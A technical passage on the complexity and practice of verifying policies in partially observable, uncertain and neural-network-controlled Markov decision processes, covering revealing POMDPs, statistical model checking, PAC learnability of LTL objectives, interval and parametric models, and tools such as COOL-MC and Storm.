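The tile puzzle needs a belief that accumulates digits indefinitely, but those digits disappear whenever the agent learns the exact state. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) call a POMDP strongly revealing if every possible move can come with a signal that identifies the new state. They call it weakly revealing if, under every policy, the agent can work out the exact state infinitely often with probability 1.

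One algorithm replaces each belief with its support, the set of states that have positive probability. A model with n states has 2^n − 1 supports, so the result is a finite MDP. In general, this loses too much information. Suppose a robot cannot see a lamp that burns out with probability 1/2 at each step. The lamp still works after k steps with probability 1/2^k, so it burns out eventually with probability 1. But the support is {working, burnt out} at every step after the start, so it doesn't show that the lamp is certain to burn out.

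Belly and colleagues prove that for strongly revealing POMDPs, the supports are enough to decide whether some policy satisfies a parity objective with probability 1. A parity objective assigns a number to each state and requires the highest number that recurs infinitely often to be even; G F a and F G a are simple cases. This problem is EXPTIME-complete. For weakly revealing POMDPs, it is EXPTIME-complete with the numbers 0, 1 and 2 but undecidable with 1, 2 and 3. The repeated door game needs 1 for listening, 2 for a right door and 3 for a wrong one, so it falls in the undecidable class.

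Later work extended this to probabilities below 1. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how to approximate the value of parity objectives in exponential time when the model is strongly revealing. *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie, 2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward is EXPTIME-complete for the same class, whereas it is impossible for POMDPs in general. The paper gives the example of sensors that sometimes fail to report but never report a wrong value.

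The doors are not revealing, because no reading is ever conclusive. They belong to another class, in which the current state, the action and the observation determine the next state, so once an agent knows the state, it never loses track of it. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues can approximate reachability for this class. The class also includes problems where the agent sees its surroundings but doesn't know which of several possible environments it is in, provided that each environment has a known prior probability.

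Adding revelations can help analyze a model that has none. Belly and colleagues give every transition a small chance of revealing the state. If no policy satisfies the objective with probability 1 in the modified model, none does in the original. The converse fails because the added revelations can make the objective achievable. At the doors, for example, the robot could now wait for a revelation and always choose correctly.

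### Checking one policy

The undecidability results do not apply to a policy that is already given and has finite memory. For example, the policy "listen until one reading leads by three, then open that door" needs seven modes, for leads from −3 to 3. Combining these with the two possible positions of the goal gives 14 states, and the goal and crash states bring the Markov chain to 16. The chain reaches the goal with probability 64/65, or about 0.985, so the policy meets a threshold of 0.95.

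The model contains the true state, and the verifier can use it even though the robot can't, so the calculation involves no beliefs. In general, n states and k modes give a Markov chain with at most n · k states, and the earlier results for Markov chains apply to it. If the model also contains choices by an environment that may see everything, the result is an MDP of the same size, and verifying it is still decidable.

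A verifier of a trained agent usually faces this problem, because training has already chosen the policy and a policy that runs on a computer has finite memory. The difficulty is then the size of the chain rather than undecidability. A recurrent neural network that carries one hundred 32-bit numbers from one step to the next could have up to 2³²⁰⁰ modes.

The undecidable problem returns when verification involves policies other than the given one. This happens when measuring how far the agent falls short of the best possible policy, or when seeking a guarantee that covers whatever policy further training produces. For such a guarantee, the bound from the fully visible MDP is often the practical choice, since it holds for every policy.

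### Several agents with separate views

In a decentralised POMDP, several agents share an objective, but each sees only its own observations. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint policy for a limited horizon is NEXPTIME-complete, even for two agents. NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, so yes answers have certificates of exponential length that an algorithm can check in exponential time. The hierarchy theorems therefore rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for this problem.

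A single agent can plan for each of its histories separately. With two agents, each agent's best choice depends on what the other will do, and each must choose without knowing which history the other has seen. The algorithm therefore has to choose both policies together, guessing them as complete tables that can be exponentially long. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump from PSPACE to the lack of a common belief. If the agents share all their observations, the problem becomes an ordinary POMDP again. Over an unlimited horizon, the two-agent problem is undecidable, as the single-agent problem already is.

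Checking given policies still means building a Markov chain. For a model with n states and two agents with k modes each, the chain has at most n · k² states, and each further agent multiplies this bound by k.

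## What can be verified when the transition probabilities are unknown?

The algorithms described so far take the exact transition probabilities as input. For many real systems nobody knows these probabilities, but one can run the system or a simulator and record what happens. These records are enough to verify a fixed policy over a limited number of steps, but verifying properties of infinite runs also requires some prior knowledge of the probabilities.

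### Testing one policy by simulation

Statistical model checking runs the system many times under one policy and counts the runs that meet the requirement. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of successes in N independent runs differs from the true probability by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this probability below δ, it is enough that

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence (ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05), this gives 18,445 runs. The estimate is then within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, which is called a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee.

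Neither the number of states nor the form of the policy, which may be a table or a neural network, makes a difference. The simulator only has to store the current state. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) reports that statistical tools can easily beat tools that explore the state space in competitions that accept PAC answers.

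Making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. For an error of one in a million, the formula gives 1.8 trillion runs. Showing that failures are rare takes far fewer runs if none of them fails. If the failure rate is at least one in a million, the probability that N runs all pass is at most (1 − 10⁻⁶)^N, which drops below 5% at about 3 million runs. So 3 million runs without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

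A test that allows one failure needs about 4.7 million runs, and the tester must choose between the two tests in advance. Suppose the tester instead plans 3 million runs and extends the test to 4.7 million if one failure occurs. If the true failure rate is exactly one in a million, this plan raises the system's overall chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Budde and colleagues warn against a similar practice, in which a tool recomputes the confidence interval after every run and stops once it is narrow enough.

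Budde and colleagues also found that many tools compute their confidence intervals with textbook approximations that are wrong more often than the stated confidence level allows. The most common one, the Wald interval, contains only 0 when no run fails. If the failure rate is 0.001 and the tool simulates 100 runs, there is a 90% chance that none fails, so the "95% confidence" interval is wrong at least 90% of the time. They recommend the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of successes and contains the true probability at least as often as its confidence level states. For an error of 0.01 at 95% confidence, it needs a little under 10,000 runs, about half as many as Hoeffding's inequality requires.

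Expected rewards are harder to estimate than probabilities. If one run in a million earns a billion points and all others earn nothing, the average is 1,000 points, but 10,000 simulated runs will probably all earn 0. An estimate therefore requires a limit on the total reward of a run. If the number of steps is fixed, multiplying it by the highest reward per step gives this limit. For runs with no step limit, Budde and colleagues prove that a suitable limit exists for every finite Markov chain, but it is too large to be practical.

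### Where simulation stops working

A simulation must end after finitely many steps. Suppose a patrolling robot crashes with probability 10⁻⁶ at each step. It eventually crashes with probability 1, so G ¬crash (the robot never crashes) has probability 0. But a run of 10,000 steps avoids a crash with probability 0.99, and simulating more runs of this length only makes the estimate of 0.99 more precise.

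For a property such as F goal, the simulator also has to detect when a run can no longer succeed. This is easy if every dead end is a single state that the process never leaves, as in most of the published benchmark models. But a dead end can also be a large set of states that the process keeps moving between. The simulator then has to store the states it has visited, which loses its memory advantage, and rule out exits not yet observed. If every possible transition has probability at least 0.01, the probability of missing an exit from a given state in 299 visits is below 5%. Without such a lower bound, no number of visits is enough to rule out an exit with this confidence.

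Another problem is that there can be too many policies to test separately. With two actions in each of thirty states, there are 2³⁰ memoryless deterministic policies. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 122,000 runs per policy is enough to have 95% confidence that every estimated success probability is within 0.01 of the true value, but this comes to about 130 trillion runs in total.

*Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Roohi and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that avoids testing every policy. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on each action's success probability and always tries the action with the highest upper bound. It stops when the bounds show whether the best policy's success probability is above or below the threshold. For properties without a step limit, the algorithm searches for a sufficient number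 of steps by checking the property and its negation at the same time.

The algorithm stops with probability 1 if the best success probability differs from the threshold. If the two are equal, no number of samples will settle the question. Even when they differ, nobody can tell in advance how many samples the algorithm will need.

### Two environments that look the same

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that this uncertainty is unavoidable. Their proof uses two mirror-image MDPs. Both start in state g and have two actions, a₁ and a₂. Under each action, the process leaves g with a small probability p and otherwise stays there.

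| | a₁ may lead to | a₂ may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| First MDP | h | q |
| Second MDP | q | h |

Once the process enters h or q, it stays there. Always choosing the right action achieves the objective F h with probability 1, and always choosing the wrong one does so with probability 0.

An agent that doesn't know which MDP it is in learns nothing until it sees a transition out of g. The probability of seeing one in N samples is at most

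1 − (1 − p)^N.

For p = 10⁻⁶ and N = 10,000, this is about 1%. In the other 99% of cases, the agent can only guess. It can't correct a wrong guess later, because the first informative transition during use is also the last.

If the agent has seen no such transition, then in at least one of the two MDPs its chance of picking a near-optimal policy is at most 1/2. Its overall probability of failure there is at least (1 − p)^N / 2. For this to be at most δ, the number of samples must satisfy

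N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the bound is 2.3 million samples for p = 10⁻⁶ and 2.3 billion for p = 10⁻⁹. It grows without limit as p approaches 0, even though both MDPs always have three states and two actions.

A PAC learning algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ, in every environment. The number of samples it uses may depend polynomially on 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists for an LTL formula exactly when the formula is finitary, which means that for some fixed H, the first H steps of a run always determine whether it satisfies the formula. For example, "a holds for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but F goal and G ¬crash are not. The theorem holds even if the learner can directly sample any action in any state.

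The argument extends from F h to every non-finitary formula by using a pattern that, after any finite number of repetitions, leaves open whether the run will satisfy the formula. For G F a, the pattern is a single a. Repeating it forever satisfies the formula, but after any finite number of repetitions the run can still violate the formula by never producing a again. The MDPs produce the pattern while the process is around g. One exit leads to repeating the pattern forever, and the other leads to a continuation with the opposite outcome for the formula. Whether the formula holds therefore again depends on a transition that the learner may never have seen.

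For finitary formulas, the problem reduces to maximising a reward over a fixed number of steps, for which PAC algorithms already existed.

Yang and colleagues also tested several published reinforcement-learning algorithms for LTL. On the mirror-image MDPs, they tried five values of p from 0.1 down to 0.001 and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each combination, they repeated the training to estimate how often the learned policy came within 0.1 of the best one. For every p, this frequency rose from 0 to 1 with more samples, but smaller values of p required more samples to reach 0.9. A second environment gave similar results. In practice p is unknown, so a user can't tell from these results how many samples are needed.

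The theorem is about learning, but the same two MDPs also limit how well a fixed policy can be verified. The policy "always a₁" satisfies F h with probability 1 in the first MDP and 0 in the second, but its runs in the two MDPs look identical until the process leaves g. So no test with a fixed number of steps can guarantee an error probability below 1/2 for every p.

### What extra knowledge is enough?

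The theorem requires one algorithm to succeed in every environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, list the assumptions behind earlier algorithms with PAC guarantees:

- Fu and Topcu (2014) assume that the learner knows which transitions are possible, though not how likely they are. In the mirror-image MDPs, this already reveals the right action.
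- An algorithm that Brázdil and others published in 2014 requires a lower bound on all the positive transition probabilities. If p is at least 0.01, 299 tries of one action reveal where it leads with probability above 95%.
- Voloshin and others (2022) assume that the learner can sample any action in any state. Since the impossibility theorem covers such learners too, this access can't be enough by itself.

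A lower bound on the transition probabilities is easy to obtain when the simulator is a program, because the probabilities appear in its code. For a physical environment, the bound is an assumption that samples can't confirm, because transitions with probabilities below the bound are the ones most likely to be missing from the samples.

Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. For a Markov chain, T is the smallest number of steps within which a run has, with probability at least 1 − ε, visited every state of some inescapable set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest such number over all memoryless deterministic policies. The first T steps of a run are usually enough to determine its long-run behavior. In the mirror-image MDPs, T grows as p shrinks.

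Their algorithm handles all omega-regular objectives, the class of properties that Büchi automata can check, which includes LTL. It works on the product of the environment and the automaton:

1. It treats a state-action pair as known once it has sampled the pair k times, and pretends that every unknown pair leads to certain success.
2. It computes the best policy for this optimistic model and follows it for T steps in the real environment.
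3. It updates the counts and repeats, until the policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The algorithm explores because it optimistically assigns high values to unknown pairs until it has sampled them often enough. With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the best one with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples is polynomial in T, 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the product.

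The polynomial can still be large. Perez and colleagues tested a small grid with a trap, where the agent has to visit two cells again and again. The product has 12 states and 4 actions, and T is 19. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the theorem requires a k of about 71 million samples per state-action pair, and it guarantees only that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. Training took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, and they suggest that the theoretical k may be needlessly large.

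The user also has to know the value of T. Perez and colleagues give a formula that bounds T in terms of the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability. In the grid example, where that probability is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19.

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) describes a more modest algorithm that does not guarantee a fixed precision. According to Yang and colleagues, it runs for a given time and then returns a policy and the ε it could establish, which may be 1 and therefore give no information about the policy's quality.

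### Changing the objective

One can also replace the LTL objective with one that is easier to learn. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves that an objective is PAC-learnable if it is uniformly continuous. An objective is uniformly continuous if for every ε there is an H such that any two runs with the same first H steps have values within ε. Discounted reward has this property because late rewards add little to the value. F goal does not, because however large H is, a run that hasn't reached the goal after H steps may still end up with value 0 or 1.

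The proof cuts off every run after H steps and applies a finite-horizon algorithm. It treats each history of up to H steps as a separate state, so the number of samples can grow exponentially with H. The 2023 definition of PAC-learnable allows this because it requires a finite bound on the number of samples, but not a polynomial one. Continuity is sufficient for PAC-learnability but not necessary.

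The theorem covers reward machines, which use an automaton to assign discounted rewards that depend on the history. It also covers several discounted substitutes for LTL. For some of these, a discount factor close enough to 1 gives a policy that is optimal for the original formula, but how close it has to be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

Suppose that in the mirror-image MDPs, reaching h after n steps has a discounted value of 0.999ⁿ. With p = 10⁻⁶, the right action has a value of about 0.001, because the process usually stays in g for around a million steps, and the wrong action has a value of 0. Every policy is then within 0.001 of the best one, so a learner meets the PAC requirement by choosing at random. The guarantee is correct, but it doesn't help someone who cares whether the agent ever reaches h.

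### Putting intervals in the model

A verifier can keep a range for each transition probability instead of a single estimate, and check the specification for all values within the ranges. A model with such ranges is called an interval MDP. Robust MDPs generalise interval MDPs by allowing an arbitrary set of distributions for each state and action.

Suppose the robot takes the long way 10,000 times, reaching the goal in 6,000 of them, returning to the junction in 3,800 and crashing in 200. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of the three frequencies gives 95% confidence that all three true probabilities are within 0.0155 of the observed frequencies.

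We can easily find the worst distribution within these ranges by giving each outcome its lower bound and then assigning the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. The crash gets its maximum of 0.0355, the goal stays at its lower bound of 0.5845, and the junction gets the remaining 0.38. "Always long" then reaches the goal with probability 0.5845/0.62, about 0.943, so the data don't yet prove that the robot meets the 0.95 requirement. With 40,000 trials and the same frequencies, the worst case rises to 0.955, which meets the requirement.

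Simulating "always long" directly would take less sampling than building the interval model. About 5,900 runs, or 9,500 moves, would be enough if 96.8% of the runs succeeded. But the interval model also covers policies that nobody has run.

Checking whether every policy meets a reachability threshold for all transition probabilities in the intervals takes polynomial time if the probabilities for each state-action pair can vary independently of those for other pairs. The check must cover the worst combination of policy and probabilities, so the possible probabilities can be treated as extra actions in a larger MDP. The linear program for this MDP may have exponentially many inequalities, one for each extreme distribution. It can still be solved in polynomial time, because some linear programming methods require only a fast way to find a violated inequality if there is one, and the greedy rule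 from the example provides this.

Finding one policy that succeeds against the worst values is harder, because the environment now works against the policy. If a state has two possible successors and both probabilities can be anything from 0 to 1, the environment can choose the successor by setting its probability to 1. Interval MDPs therefore include reachability games with both random moves and an opponent, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

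The impossibility theorem still applies to interval models. Suppose the robot has spent 10,000 steps at a charging station without leaving. With 95% confidence, its probability of leaving at each step is below 0.0003, but may still be positive. If it is positive, the robot eventually leaves with probability 1, so the interval model can't guarantee any positive probability of staying at the station forever. A Markov chain fitted to the logs of a language-model agent has the same limitation.

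### When several transitions share an unknown

Treating unknown probabilities as independent can make the worst case too pessimistic. Suppose a robot tosses the same biased coin twice and needs heads first and tails second. If heads has an unknown probability x between 0.4 and 0.6, the robot succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which lies between 0.24 and 0.25. An interval model allows the coin's bias to change between tosses, so the success probability ranges from 0.16 to 0.36.

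Parametric MDPs preserve the connection between transition probabilities by writing them as polynomials in shared parameters, such as x and 1 − x. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (Junges, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with Knuth and Yao's method for simulating a six-sided die with coin tosses. With fair coins, the probability of rolling a "two" is 1/6. If the method alternates between two coins that show heads with probabilities 0.4 and 0.7, it falls to 1/10. Replacing 0.4 and 0.7 with x and y makes it possible to ask how biased the coins can be before the probability falls to 3/20.

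The complexity of such questions is closely tied to the existential theory of the reals (ETR), as it is for POMDP policies with a fixed number of memory modes. The theory is the set of true statements that begin "there are real numbers x₁, …, xₙ such that" and continue with polynomial equations and inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". For example, "there is an x with x² = 2" is true and "there is an x with x² < 0" is false. ETR is also the name of the class of problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether such a statement is true.

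The class lies between NP and PSPACE. It contains NP because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, so real variables can represent true and false. Nobody has shown that it is in NP. Guessing a solution doesn't work because the solution may be irrational, and even a whole number can be too long to write down in polynomial time if the equations require repeated squaring.

Reachability with parameters belongs to the class because the usual equations for the probabilities are polynomial. They multiply unknown transition probabilities by unknown success probabilities, so they are no longer linear. In the other direction, a Markov chain can evaluate a polynomial. Passing an x-coin and then a y-coin multiplies x by y, and a random branch adds terms with fixed weights. Negative terms can be rewritten, for instance as

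−xy = (1 − x)y + (1 − y) − 1,

where the final −1 only shifts the threshold. Junges and colleagues conclude that finding parameters for a chain is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in several variables has a root. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), this holds even for chains without cycles.

The table gives the complexity of deciding whether suitable parameter values exist when every parametric transition has probability x or 1 − x for some parameter x.

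| Requirement | Fixed number of parameters | Any number |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain: probability at least (or at most) 1/2 | polynomial time | ETR-complete |
| Markov chain: probability above (or below) 1/2 | polynomial time | NP-hard |
| MDP: some policy reaches at least 1/2 | in NP | ETR-complete |
| MDP: every policy reaches at least 1/2 | in NP | ETR-complete |
| Probability 1, parameters may be 0 or 1 | polynomial time | NP-complete |
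| Probability 1, parameters strictly between 0 and 1 | polynomial time | polynomial time |

The last row is easy because it depends only on the graph of possible moves, which the parameters can't change. The threshold 1/2 represents any other, since adding a random step at the start can shift it.

A safety guarantee usually has to hold for all parameter values in a range. An algorithm that searches for suitable values can prove this by showing that no value in the range violates the guarantee. This takes polynomial time for a large Markov chain with two unknown coin biases. If each of a thousand components has its own unknown failure rate that affects many transitions, the general ETR bound applies.

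## What does it cost to verify a policy that is a neural network?

How hard the policy is to verify depends more on the environment than on the network. If the environment is a finite MDP with a manageable number of states, a tool can run the network once in each state the policy can reach and then check the resulting Markov chain. If the inputs are continuous, such as distances and angles, determining whether any input leads to a bad action is NP-complete, even for a single decision. If such a network keeps acting without a time limit, no algorithm can always tell whether the system will ever reach a bad state.

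The results below concern networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), a common type of artificial neuron. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get a number z, then outputs relu(z) = max(0, z). The last layer has one output per action, and the policy picks the action with the largest output.

| Environment | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Finite, states listed | How likely is the policy to reach a bad state? | polynomial time |
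| Continuous, one decision | Does any input in a region give a bad action? | NP-complete |
| Continuous, one decision | What fraction of the region gives a bad action? | #P-hard |
| Continuous, H steps (in unary) | Can the process reach a bad state? | NP-complete |
| Continuous, no step limit, limited precision | Can the process reach a bad state? | PSPACE-complete |
| Continuous, no step limit, exact numbers | Can the process reach a bad state? | undecidable |

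In the last three rows, the environment must be piecewise linear, meaning that it follows one of finitely many linear rules, depending on the state.

### A finite environment

The tool COOL-MC builds a Markov chain, starting from the initial state. It runs the network to get an action, adds the possible next states with their probabilities, and repeats this for every new state. It then passes the finished chain to the model checker Storm. The network only has to produce an action for each state, so its internal structure doesn't matter.

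Gross (2026) applies the tool *COOL-MC* to a neural-network policy for maintaining three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year, the policy chooses between no work, minor work, major work and replacement for each bridge, within a budget renewed every four years. The network has four hidden layers of 512 neurons, which gives it roughly 800,000 weights.

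The full MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. Under the trained policy, only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions remain, and building and checking the resulting Markov chain took 51 seconds. Running the network in all these states takes about 23 billion multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in seconds. A network with twice as many weights would double the number of multiplications, while a fourth bridge could multiply the number of states by up to ten.

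Storm computed a probability of 0.0355 that at least one bridge fails. For the full MDP, it found that the best policy has a failure probability of 0. Gross cautions that the model uses artificial deterioration rates, so these figures don't apply to real bridges.

Gross also changed the network's inputs and repeated the check. Rounding the condition of bridge 1 to three levels barely changed the failure probability, but always giving the network a year from the last four years of the plan raised it to 0.0754. The policy apparently does too little maintenance near the end of the plan, when training no longer penalises later failures.

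In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model writes the weights of a small policy network directly, without training. The model checker Storm then computes the probability that the policy meets a PCTL requirement. If the probability is too low, the language model receives the result and edits the weights.

The experiments covered two language models and three environments, with at most 14,551 states and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. In all 18 runs, the first network that the pipeline accepted already achieved the highest possible probability. In one environment, a taxi must complete two jobs and refuel on the way. Four of the six taxi networks also completed three jobs with probability 1, in a model with 16,496 states, and the other two with probability 0. The two-job check could not detect this because the failures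 occur after the second job.

A further experiment required that, until the taxi had completed both jobs, it never carry a passenger while it had fewer than 4 units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. The language model then edited the weights to correct the other choices, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but reduced the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. A high share of optimal actions is therefore weak evidence that whole runs will meet a requirement, since a single wrong action can ruin every run if it comes in a state that every run visits. After receiving Storm's result, the language model repaired the network in one further edit.

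COOL-MC requires a memoryless policy. A recurrent network carries numbers from one step to the next, and it may hold different numbers after every history. If each step has two possible outcomes, there are about a million histories after 20 steps and 10³⁰ after 100. The Markov chain can therefore become far too large to verify, even if the environment has few states.

### One decision over a region of inputs

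Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give the example of a robot with an obstacle directly ahead. Its sensors measure distances with a small error, so the same situation can produce any input in a box, which is a range of values for each sensor. The robot must not choose "forward" for any input in the box.

Deciding whether a bad input exists is in NP because each ReLU has only two modes. It is "on" if it passes its sum through and "off" if it outputs 0. Once we fix the mode of every neuron, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can determine whether a bad input exists with those modes. The list of modes is therefore a short certificate. However, k neurons have up to 2^k combinations of modes.

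Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that the problem is also NP-hard. In 2021, Marco Sälzer and Martin Lange repaired gaps in the proof and showed that a single hidden layer is enough. We can see why by turning a logical formula with n variables and m clauses into such a network:

1. Each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1. The literal "x" has the value x, and "not x" has the value 1 − x.
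2. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its literals to get s and computes 1 − relu(1 − s). If all inputs are 0 or 1, the result is 1 for a true clause and 0 for a false one.
3. For each variable, the network computes 2 relu(x − 1/2) + 2 relu(1/2 − x). This is 1 if x is 0 or 1, and less than 1 in between.
4. The output is the sum of all these terms. It reaches m + n exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

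Step 3 is necessary because the inputs are continuous. No true-or-false assignment satisfies all four of the clauses "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y", but setting both inputs to 1/2 gives every clause the value 1. With the extra terms, the output is 4 at this point and 5 at each of the four true-or-false assignments, so it never reaches the required 6.

If the formula is unsatisfiable, the network's output is at most m + n − 1. Estimating the network's maximum output with an error below 1/2 is therefore also NP-hard, so the difficulty doesn't come from tiny numerical differences.

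Practical verifiers avoid most of the 2^k combinations by computing a range for each neuron's sum over the box. If the range is entirely positive or negative, the neuron's mode is settled. If the resulting bounds on the outputs don't rule out the bad action, the verifier divides the box into smaller ones, or considers the two modes of an unsettled neuron separately, and recomputes the bounds. The running time therefore depends heavily on how many neurons remain unsettled, so a large network can be easier to check over a small box than a small network over a large box.

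ACAS Xu is a standard benchmark made up of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. According to Marzari and colleagues, many tools perform similarly on it. On networks trained by reinforcement learning for other tasks, tools that propagate bounds clearly outperform exact solvers as the number of checks grows.

In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report that eight teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams ran their tools on hardware of equal cost and had to finalise the tools' settings before the final tests became public. The competition's specification format describes constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. To express a question about several time steps in this format, a user must first combine those steps into one larger network.

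### How likely is a bad decision?

Marzari and colleagues report, citing earlier work, that computing the exact fraction of a region that leads to bad actions is #P-hard. A network can turn a continuous input x into a bit by computing relu(z) − relu(z − 1), where z = K(x − 1/2) for large K. The result is 0 when x ≤ 1/2 and 1 when x ≥ 1/2 + 1/K. Further neurons can then test whether the bits satisfy a logical formula.

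If the n inputs are uniformly distributed, the probability that at least one of them falls in a narrow range between 0 and 1 is at most n/K. With K = n · 2^(n+2), the fraction of inputs that pass the test is close enough to the fraction of satisfying assignments to determine their exact number. K has little more than n binary digits, so the network stays small.

Sampling can estimate the fraction without this difficulty, with the same PAC guarantee as for simulated runs. Finding the bad inputs takes more work. On an aircraft collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the entire bad region. PREMAP covered 90.8% of it in 12.8 seconds without including any good inputs. RF-ProVe, which relies on sampling, covered 90.5% in 0.3 seconds with an error of 0.06%.

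### When the network acts again and again

During a run, the network's action changes the environment, and the new state determines the network's next input. Dividing each continuous variable into intervals could make the environment finite, but six variables with 100 intervals each give 10¹² cells. The network may also output different actions within one cell, so each cell requires a region check of the kind just described.

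Verifying a neural network policy is undecidable when numbers are exact and the number of steps is unlimited. Koiran, Cosnard and Garzon (1994), in *Computability with low-dimensional dynamical systems*, proved that repeatedly applying a piecewise-linear map to two numbers can simulate any Turing machine, with the tape stored in the numbers' digits.

Suppose the tape contains only the symbols a and b, which we write as the digits 1 and 3 in base 4. The number x stores the symbol under the head and everything to its right, and y stores everything to its left, starting with the nearest symbol. If the machine reads b, writes a and moves right, the numbers change as follows:

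x ← 4x − 3 and y ← (y + 1)/4.

The first rule removes the b from x, and the second puts an a at the front of y. Both are linear. An extra digit can store the machine's internal state, and this state and the symbols near the head determine which rule applies. An algorithm that could decide whether the two numbers ever enter a given region could therefore solve the halting problem.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so its output can't jump between the rule for a and the rule for b. If the first symbol is a, x lies between 1/3 and 1/2, and if it is b, x lies between 5/6 and 1. No tape gives a value between 1/2 and 5/6, so the network's output there doesn't matter as long as it joins the two rules continuously.

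Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, note that an earlier undecidability proof for neural agents without memory fails because it builds a discontinuous step function out of ReLUs, which is impossible. The conclusion still holds. *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability* (2016) states that reachability is undecidable even for continuous piecewise-linear maps in two or more dimensions, and ReLU networks can compute all such maps.

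Reachability may be easier to decide in one dimension. According to *Reachability in Injective Piecewise Affine Maps* (2023), nobody knows whether it is decidable there, even for maps with only two linear pieces.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that verification is undecidable for recurrent networks. In their proof, the network does all the computing, and the environment only returns each action as the next observation.

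Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of states is finite and the problem is decidable. It is then PSPACE-complete, according to *On The Complexity of Bounded Time and Precision Reachability*. Two 32-bit numbers already have 2⁶⁴ combinations, so listing every state is impractical.

### A limited number of steps

A verifier can check H steps by joining H copies of the network and the environment into one large network. A certificate for a violation lists the mode of every neuron at every step, along with the environment's choices. The problem therefore stays in NP, but the number of combinations of neuron modes grows from 2^k to 2^(Hk).

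Bounds also become less precise with every step. Hosseini and colleagues illustrate this with a small recurrent network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Its memory z starts at 0 and changes at each step according to

z ← relu(relu(x₂ − x₁) − relu(x₁ + x₂) + z).

The second term is always at least as large as the first, so z stays at 0. A verifier that bounds each term separately finds only that the first is at most 1 and the second is at least 0. Its upper bound for z is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three, so it can't prove that z is at most 2 after three steps.

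Their method tries such bounds first because they are fast to compute. If the bounds are too loose, it solves an exact mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. These variables record whether each neuron is on or off, and the bounds fix some of them in advance.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft in unpredictable wind, with a policy that has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. They checked whether the lander would tilt by less than 6 degrees after a given number of steps, whatever the wind did. The table compares the method's running times with those of two earlier ones. One, by Michael Akintunde, Alessio Lomuscio and others, unrolls the recurrent network into an ordinary one. The other, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, encodes it directly as a mixed-integer program.

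| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Direct encoding (2023) | With bounds (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 6 | over 10,000 s | 93 s | 73 s |
| 10 | over 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The 2025 method is over a hundred times as fast as direct encoding at three steps, where bounds alone are enough, but only 3.5 times as fast at ten steps. The standard simulator runs at 50 steps per second, so ten steps cover a fifth of a second of flight. In another experiment, with two or four agents moving towards landmarks, running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

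The model assigns no probabilities to the wind, so the result covers every possible wind but doesn't give the probability of a violation. Computing that probability is #P-hard even for a single decision, and it would be at least as hard here. The method replaces the simulator's trigonometric functions with piecewise-linear approximations, so its guarantee applies to the approximated environment.

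### Proofs without a time limit

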